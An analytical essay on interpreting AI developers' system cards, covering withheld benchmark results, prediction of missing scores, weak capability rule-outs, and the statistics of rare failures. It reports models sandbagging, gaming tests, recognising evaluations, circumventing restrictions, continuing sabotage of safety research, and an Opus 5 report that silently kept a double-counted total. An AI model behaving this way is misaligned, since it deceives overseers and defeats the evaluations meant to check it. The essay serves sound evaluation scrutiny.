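The study is good evidence that partial disclosure helps, but it doesn't test how people interpret missing information, because the experimenters decided what to reveal and the participants had no reason to suspect a seller of hiding anything.

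### Innocent reasons for a gap

The cost of running a test is a better excuse for a missing result than the cost of publishing one, because the developer decides whether to pay for the test before it knows the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. That could explain why a small company skipped a long test of AI agents, but not why a company that spends billions on computing skipped a multiple-choice test.

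Dangerous content in transcripts is a good reason to withhold them, but seldom a reason to withhold the scores as well. A criminal could, however, use a very high virology score to choose a model.

A developer may also leave out a result because the test is irrelevant to the model or out of date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that developers often report different sets of benchmarks for newer models than for older ones. The claim that a test is out of date is more convincing if the developer replaced it with a harder one on the same subject than if the card no longer covers that subject.

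### The case of Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that xAI didn't respond when asked whether a card existed. The year before, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which included a promise to be transparent about risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results.

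In Dye's model, Hendrycks's statement raises p. It was good news about how careful xAI had been, but it should have made readers more worried about the results, because a lack of testing was no longer a likely explanation for their absence. He didn't list the tests, so readers still couldn't be sure whether xAI had run any particular one. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, complained about this: "One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly".

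xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. xAI described Grok 4's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On a virology test, it scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. (xAI used only text questions, and the card doesn't specify whether the experts answered the same ones.) xAI had added filters for biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

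A reader who guessed from xAI's silence in July that some of the results were alarming would have been right about biology. But this is weak evidence that xAI was hiding them, because it published the biology scores itself six weeks later, along with a 43% dishonesty rate on a test that pressures the model to lie. A company trying to hide bad results would probably have left these out. xAI may just have been slow, or wanted its filters ready first.

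The card also can't show what xAI knew on launch day. It covers the versions on sale in August, and xAI had changed Grok's prompts since the July launch. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful chat requests in the card's tests, but xAI attributes much of this to instructions in the system prompt, so the figure is little evidence of how the July version behaved. The biology scores probably do apply to the July version, because xAI removed the safeguards for those tests and changing the prompt doesn't add virology knowledge to a model.

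The August card described xAI's filters but did not report how often they failed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reports that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the request included a prompt injection. Nobody outside xAI could have known in August whether the company had such figures for Grok 4.

xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* includes two kinds of biology test, and specifies that the results come from the final deployed version unless stated otherwise. If xAI released its next model without any biology results, readers should be much more suspicious than they were in July 2025, because they now know that it routinely runs these tests.

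### Predicting the missing scores

A reader can also try to estimate what a missing score would have been. Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research built a tool, BenchPress, that does this, mainly so that developers can run fewer tests. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026, which covered 2,604 of the 11,172 possible pairs of model and benchmark (23.3%).

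BenchPress first converts each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), so that a rise from 97% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 52%. Then it puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each score as a sum:

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset is how far the model's known scores are above or below the average, and the benchmark offset is the same for the benchmark. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark. They allow for some models being unusually good at some kinds of test. To find them, BenchPress holds the v's fixed and calculates the u's that best fit the published scores, then holds the u's fixed and calculates the v's, and repeats this many times. A small penalty keeps the values from becoming extreme. Finally, BenchPress converts the prediction back to a percentage.

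Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the table and looked for the two strongest patterns. One was general capability, and the other separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. They report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps, but those parts are small, which makes the figure less impressive. The part with the most benchmarks covers 13 but includes only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways. Two factors also predicted hidden scores more accurately than one factor or several, which is better evidence for two factors.

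In a test of the finished method, BenchPress predicted a hidden half of each model's known scores from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points. BenchPress put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart.

They also simulated the arrival of 27 new models, using only data from before each model's release. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement arises because they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are zero, and the median of all 30 is only the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores that were actually predicted.

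Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were more accurate for models and benchmarks that had many published scores or closely resembled others in the table. Errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely. They combined factors like these with a measure of how much several prediction methods disagreed to rank the predictions by risk. Among the 20% of predictions ranked least risky, the median error was 1.8 points.

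All of these checks use published scores. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, point out that classical methods for filling in tables assume the gaps are random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their data are not random, since popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. Developers also choose which of their scores to publish, which can cause a bias that the checks don't detect.

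Suppose the differences between models' scores on a benchmark and the scores expected from their other results are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7 points, and developers publish only the scores that are higher than expected. The published scores will then be 5.6 points higher than expected on average, and the withheld ones 5.6 points lower. A method fitted only to the published scores will underestimate the benchmark's difficulty by 5.6 points, so its predictions for the withheld scores will be about 11 points too high on average. But if someone tests the method by holding out some of the published scores and predicting them, the median error will be only about 3 points.

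Real developers don't select this strictly, and scores from third parties reduce the problem. It's hard to know how much they reduce it, because the BenchPress paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of scores that come from a model's own developer, about half and about four fifths. Saha and colleagues trained their own method partly on artificial tables in which the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. This is sensible, but they can't confirm that it corrects for developers' choices without the withheld scores.

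A low predicted score isn't evidence that a developer concealed a bad result. BenchPress calculates the prediction from other scores, so it would be the same whether the developer had run the test and withheld the result or had never run it. More than three quarters of the table is empty, and most of those gaps probably have ordinary explanations. At most, a low prediction shows that the developer would have had a motive to withhold the result.

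Running the omitted tests would provide stronger evidence and could also reveal cherry-picking. But even if the models did much worse than predicted, the developer might have skipped the tests because it expected to do badly, rather than run them and withheld the results.

### When the law requires publication

What a reader can infer from an unpublished result depends partly on whether the law requires the company to publish it or only to report it to the government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* in The Information. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. They send their summaries of the risks from using models internally to a state office instead of publishing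 them.

New York's RAISE Act also makes only some disclosures public. Large developers must publish their safety protocols, but they report serious incidents to the state. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and must publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce risks.

If a company covered by SB 53 released a new frontier model with no report at all, readers could infer that it had either broken the law or thought the law didn't apply. A missing result for a single test is still ambiguous, because the law requires only a summary, and a company could write that its tests found a low risk without giving any scores. The law also allows companies to redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. If a redaction is marked, readers can tell that something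 was withheld, but not whether it was unfavorable.

If the report goes only to a regulator, the lack of a public version is almost no evidence about the results, since the company has to submit them whether good or bad. The regulator's reaction is also hard for the public to interpret. A regulator that does nothing may be satisfied with the report or short of staff, and like an evaluator bound by confidentiality, it may not be free to explain.

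A duty to publish results can also discourage testing, because a company that must publish whatever it finds can avoid publishing bad results only by not running the tests. The law therefore needs to specify which tests a company must run as well as what it must publish. SB 53 mostly leaves this to the companies, which describe their approach in their own frameworks. xAI (2025) says that its framework, updated on 30 December, complies with the law. If a framework names a specific test, readers know that the company was supposed to run it, and the test's absence from the report is a possible violation.

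Drew reports that, according to company documents, xAI violated its safety policy almost immediately after publishing it in August 2025, by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Outsiders could notice this only because the policy was specific enough to violate, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

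## Judging a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A company usually wants to conclude from low scores that its model can't do something dangerous. This is much harder to establish than the opposite, even if the company names its tests in advance and publishes every score. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write exploits. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool the model needed or stopped it too early.

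### Why a failure shows less than a success

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives examples of poor elicitation. For example, Meta concluded from low scores on some hacking tests that its model was far from dangerous. Other researchers then let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores gave no reason to believe that.

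Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Some of the difference between the testers' results may come from their methods, since Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Still, the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differ by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

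A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, but about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will usually fail a single-attempt test, but a hacker can run it repeatedly until it succeeds.

A measured score is therefore roughly a lower bound on what a model can do. The exceptions are errors that raise scores, which can happen when the model has seen leaked test items in training, when it cheats, or when the grader is too lenient. For example, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Such errors weaken a claim that a model can do something but not a claim that it can't, because without them the score would have been even lower.

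How much a failure should reassure a reader depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it can't pass the test. If a capable model would pass with probability q, then after a failure the chance that the model has the ability is

0.3(1 − q) / [0.3(1 − q) + 0.7]

The failure lowers the chance from 30% to 4% if q is 90%, to 18% if q is 50%, and only to 26% if q is 20%. Companies don't publish q, so a reader has to estimate it from how they designed and ran the test.

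### What a sound rule-out claim needs

One of the better recent examples is an internal test of AI research ability, which Anthropic built from real engineering problems its staff had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would reach 85%.

The claim starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause harm and what the AI would have to contribute. Here, the worry is that AI could do the work of top researchers and dramatically speed up progress in dangerous fields. Without a threat model, it's hard to tell whether a test is relevant. A model's score on a virology quiz has different implications for the risk from a student who has never used a pipette than for the risk from a state weapons programme.

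A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should be one that anyone with the ability would pass, which favours easy tests. Someone who can't handle a pipette can't make a virus, so failing a pipetting test is strong evidence that the ability is missing. Failing an exam on obscure virology is weaker evidence, because many competent virologists would fail it too. However, models soon pass easy tests, and a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The company then has to find a harder test or another argument.

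The company should also set the threshold in advance, because otherwise it can change the threshold after seeing the score. Anthropic's 85% is most convincing if Anthropic chose it before any model came close. A company can also change its definition of the danger. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But in June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and still placed the model below CB-2. That placement would have been harder to defend under the old wording, at least as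 ConductAtlas paraphrases it.

Strong elicitation means good prompts and tools, a generous budget, several attempts and no refusals. Testers also have to consider whether the model is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI grader check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was relying on the model's visible reasoning to reveal any plan to underperform, at least occasionally. Anthropic also admitted that it had under-elicited the model on a test of planning sabotage, which reduced its confidence in the result. Few companies volunteer this kind of information, which is more useful to readers than a more precise score.

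A human baseline shows what the score means in practice. Anthropic's test has one built in, since its staff solved the problems.

Finally, the score needs to be far enough below the threshold to allow for later improvement. People find better prompts and tools after a release, as OpenAI did when it nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. To get from 55.8% to 85%, Opus 5.5 would have to solve about two thirds of the problems it failed. That is a reasonable margin for a model that Anthropic can withdraw or restrict. A company that lets people download its model can't take it back, so it needs a larger margin.

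### What three system cards left out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and turned most of these requirements into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and how the results were interpreted. The standard covers only how well a test is reported, so a company could meet every criterion with a useless test if it described the test fully.

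Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two of them independently graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. (For Gemini, only one of them made the initial assessment.)

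They counted 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partially by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully, but no company combined these good practices. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

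None of the reports met the other seven criteria. In particular, none included an example question, full details of the elicitation, or the conditions that would have falsified the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious. If a company says its results show a model is below a threshold but can't say which results would have shown the opposite, readers can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, not for binding rules.

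The comparison used reports chosen partly because they were unusually detailed, so most other companies' reports were probably worse. However, it excluded trials with human participants and open-ended testing by experts, so it covers only part of each company's evidence.

An omission from an evaluation report can greatly change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to select one answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

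A reader of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology, but results on the harder version suggest that o3 was better. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A ceiling as low as 59% would be odd unless many of the questions were flawed, so chance may have contributed, and OpenAI also used a slightly different set of questions. OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference, though it couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which hadn't yet been published. Human experts score 22.1% on this test, which xAI later used as the baseline for Grok 4, so both models were already well above expert level.

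Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological benchmarks only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, which sounds like ordinary progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

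The virology comparison is unfair because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Gemini still matches or beats the experts in the other five comparisons. Google could therefore no longer argue that the model was safe because it knew less than an expert, and would have needed a different argument. These results don't show that Gemini could help somebody make a weapon, since answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

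### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

Stein-Perlman thinks the companies mostly failed to give that argument. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3, which nearly reached the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI didn't explain why these results left o3 short of the threshold. Google said that Gemini didn't "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks, but shared only the six benchmarks. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold, but didn't make clear which tests this conclusion was based on.

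Stein-Perlman's criticism of the hacking tests is similar. OpenAI concluded that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never specified what score would have been enough. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than a model that had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google didn't state a threshold either.

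He is right that these conclusions don't follow from the published evidence, though they may still be true. His evidence on elicitation is weaker. He says he cherry-picked the examples, so they show that companies sometimes elicit badly, but not how often.

The companies have some good reasons for what they leave out. Details of elicitation can be commercially valuable or help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, which would publicly confirm that the work was sound. Rigid thresholds can also be a mistake when nobody knows exactly what a score implies. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk. But a company that judges risk as a whole can still describe the results that would have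 changed its mind, and doing so has very little downside.

Part of the criticism no longer applies to the system cards of 2026, mainly because companies have stopped claiming that their best models are below the lower thresholds. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The disputed claim is now that the model is below CB-2.

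Anthropic bases that claim on reports from expert testers, who found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic concludes that the model can't substitute for scarce experts. This is a much better explanation than Stein-Perlman found in 2025, and readers can assess it. The model's difficulty producing new ideas is a good reason, since CB-2 is about novel weapons. Its reliance on abstracts is a weaker reason, because a well-resourced team could give it the full papers and tell it to read them.

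As recently as July, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had reached the ceiling of Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was "going on vibes". The 85% mark for AI research is the kind of information he asked for. There is still no comparable number for CB-2.

Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2 largely because Opus 5.5 is below it and Sonnet is less capable on most tests. It applies similar reasoning to Claude Haiku 5.5. For CB-1, it ran only automated tests on Haiku. Stein-Perlman rejected this kind of argument in 2025, when Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. He was right then, because Anthropic hadn't ruled out the danger for Opus 4, and a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

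Comparing a model with a stronger one gives better evidence when the stronger model is itself below the threshold, but the weaker model must also be weaker at every relevant capability. Haiku, for example, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new ones. The verdicts on different models also aren't independent evidence, because if Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, it may well be wrong about the smaller models too.

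Two of Stein-Perlman's complaints therefore still hold. Companies seldom state what would change their conclusions about biology, and outsiders can't tell how good the elicitation was. Outside evaluators can help with the second problem, and Anthropic reports that METR's testing agreed with the company's verdict on AI research.

### Treating a model as dangerous

Anthropic is careful to write that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. The classification is a precaution, which means that Anthropic isn't willing to argue that the model lacks the ability and has added safeguards to match. It doesn't establish that the model has the ability, so citing it as proof that AI lets amateurs make weapons would be a mistake. Anthropic made the same kind of decision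 in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of this threshold.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show how a precaution differs from a finding. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI says a model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

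By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra meets the threshold. This is a positive claim about the model's abilities, whereas in August readers could conclude only that OpenAI's tests no longer ruled the danger out. A demonstration could support the September claim, which doesn't depend on whether the elicitation was good enough.

A precautionary label also covers a wide range of abilities. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have the same label, CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet Anthropic restricts Opus 5.5's help with sensitive biology research more broadly, and estimates the two smaller models are well below Opus 5.5 at developing novel weapons. Here the safeguards are more informative than the label. The label may also weaken the incentive to measure, because a company that has already decided to apply the safeguards gains little from an expensive trial to find out whether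 they're necessary.

### No significant effect is not evidence of no effect

The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows how difficult it is to measure whether AI helps novices. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI companies' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

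The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that AI doesn't help novices make viruses. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

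The trial was designed for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. That is a ratio of about 2.15, and the trial couldn't exclude a relative benefit that large. It did exclude the planned absolute benefit of 22 percentage points, since the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Whether the relative or the absolute benefit matters more depends on the threat model. Doubling a small success rate is alarming if thousands of people might try, but if only a handful would, a gain of a few percentage points adds less than one expected success.

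Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

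The AI group also did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, but it is consistent with AI helping people get started more than it helps them finish.

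To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a benefit would be worrying, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. The combined estimate rules out a threefold increase per task, subject to the statistical model's assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a twofold increase. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in this trial.

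The elicitation was also far from the strongest possible. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped ordinary novices. That is the right thing to measure for some threats, but Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case.

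The participants had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, the same generation of models that was matching or beating experts on biology benchmarks. Access to these models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, so the companies' 2025 claims look more reasonable in hindsight than they did from the companies' reports alone. But the results came out in February 2026, long after those claims, and they can't show how much Astra or Opus 5.5 would help a novice.

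## Judging a claim that a model rarely misbehaves

When a company can no longer argue that its model is unable to do harm, it has to argue partly from the model's behaviour. In a typical claim, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual responses from the model). Such a rate is hard to check because even a large test may contain no examples of a rare behaviour.

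### What zero failures show

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model never fails in n test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean runs.

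Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5 has 129 scenarios in which the model comes across hidden malicious instructions, and the attacker gets ten attempts at each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, all 1,290 attempts failed, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.23% if the attempts are independent. But if the ten attempts at a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 129 independent results, and the limit is 2.3%.

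Another test on the same card shows how strongly failures can cluster. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All 15 were in the same scenario, so the attacker succeeded there about 7.5% of the time. For a customer whose system resembles that scenario, the 7.5% rate is the relevant one, not the 0.54%. Only one of the 14 scenarios showed such a weakness, so the 95% interval for the share of scenarios that have one is about 1% to 31%.

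The 3/n rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of future uses. Attackers look for a prompt that works and then use it repeatedly, so the rule is much better suited to accidents than to attacks. A prompt that only one user in a million would write by accident will almost certainly be missing from a random test, but if somebody posts it online, thousands of people may try it the next day.

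For attacks, it's more useful to know how hard a skilled attacker tried. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models before it attacked Opus 5. One that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better, so the published rate could be too low. But Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect, so the rate could instead be too high.

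### Correcting for the grader

The failures in a report are the ones the grader found. If the grader catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, and the true failure rate is t, then the share of replies it flags is

flagged = c × t + f × (1 − t)

and therefore

t = (flagged − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the grader flags 1% of replies, catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies. The true failure rate is then (0.01 − 0.005)/(0.70 − 0.005), or about 0.7%. A test with 10,000 replies would contain about 72 failures. The grader would catch about 50 of them, miss 22, and wrongly flag about 50 good replies.

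The corrected rate depends on the two figures for the grader's accuracy, which are also estimated from a sample. If the developer measured f by having people check 1,000 good replies, of which the grader had flagged five, the 95% interval for f is about 0.2% to 1.2%. The true failure rate would be 1.1% if f were 0.2%, but it could be zero if f were 1.2%, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Uncertainty about c matters less here. If the grader had caught 70 out of 100 known failures, the interval for c would be 60% to 78%, and the corrected rate would stay between about 0.6% and 0.8%.

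When failures are rare, the developer should therefore worry first about false alarms, which are easy to remove. People can read the 100 flagged replies and throw out the 50 that were fine. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 9,900 unflagged replies.

Anthropic checked for sandbagging this way. An AI grader rated 850 transcripts from Opus 5's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above 1 out of 10. In 16 of those 18, the model had found a way to game the test for a higher score but did not use it. Someone who saw only the grader's ratings might have reported possible sandbagging in 2.1% of transcripts, even though nearly all of those showed good behaviour.

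The same correction applies to the monitoring result. If the monitor caught half of the attempts to get around restrictions, "fewer than 0.01%" becomes "fewer than 0.02%". That is still a very low rate per completion, but an AI agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. If each job has 200 completions, and attempts are spread evenly among jobs, up to 4% of jobs could include an attempt.

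### Test prompts and real traffic

A failure rate also depends on how many of the prompts were difficult. In this invented example, a developer deliberately fills half of its test with hard prompts, which make up only one in a thousand prompts in real use:

| | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.01% | 50% | 99.9% |

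The model fails 1% of the test but only 0.012% of real prompts, so the test rate is about 84 times too high as a forecast of failures in real use. The developer has done nothing wrong, because a test made of ordinary prompts would rarely produce a failure the developer could learn from.

In the main alignment test for Opus 5, an AI investigator conducts about 3,200 sessions with the model, based on about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. A judge model then scores the sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including some that are very unlikely to come up. For instance, it scores a conversation about personal finances for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often difficult to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. Even a comparison can depend on the mix of prompts, since one model may be safer on the hard prompts and the other on ordinary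 ones.

To estimate the failure rate in real use from test results, the developer has to multiply the failure rate in each category of prompt by that category's share of real traffic, then add up the results. Outsiders seldom know those shares. The estimate is also reliable only if the test includes every important category and its prompts resemble real ones within each category.

Re-weighting is also imprecise, because it gives the most weight to ordinary prompts, the category in which the test finds the fewest failures. In the example, ordinary prompts are so common that they cause five sixths of the failures in real use. But a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably find no failures among them, and the 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on their failure rate, which is 25 times the true overall rate.

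The Opus 5 card lets readers roughly compare how often models misbehave in a test and in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave each model the record of an AI agent that had begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often the model actively continued the sabotage. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.13%) and Claude Mythos 5 in 13.6%, about a hundred times as often. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, however, the two models got around restrictions at about the same rate, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

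These results are compatible, because sabotaging research is much worse than getting around a web filter, and a model could be prone to one without the other. Anthropic's staff also presumably don't often hand a model a half-finished act of sabotage. The 13.6% is a good reason to worry about what Mythos 5 would do in that position, for example if it took over the work of another agent that had gone wrong. It would be a very bad estimate of how often Mythos 5 sabotages anything in ordinary use.

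### When the model recognises the test

Re-weighting doesn't help if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. The simplest check is to count how often its output mentions that it might be in a test. In AISI's sabotage tests, Opus 5's output mentioned this in 9.8% of runs that started from scratch and 2.8% of runs that continued existing sabotage. AISI attributes these low rates mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic.

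A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked which was which. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, Mythos 5 88%, and the older Opus 4.7 72%. If a model can tell the transcripts apart in a share k of pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 95% accuracy implies Opus 5 could tell them apart in about 90% of pairs.

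AISI told the model to look for the difference and gave it both versions to compare, which is much easier than noticing something odd in the middle of a task, so the model may recognise fewer than 90% of tests as it works. But it can recognise them, and the 9.8% may greatly understate how often it does.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense-auditing task whose instructions mentioned no grader, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and planned, in its visible reasoning, to point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", and the model's final report included the double-counted total without any note. A model generates these descriptions, so they could be wrong. Still, they are a reason not to be very reassured by Anthropic's finding that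 Opus 5 voices suspicions less often than other recent Claude models, a change that Anthropic can't explain.

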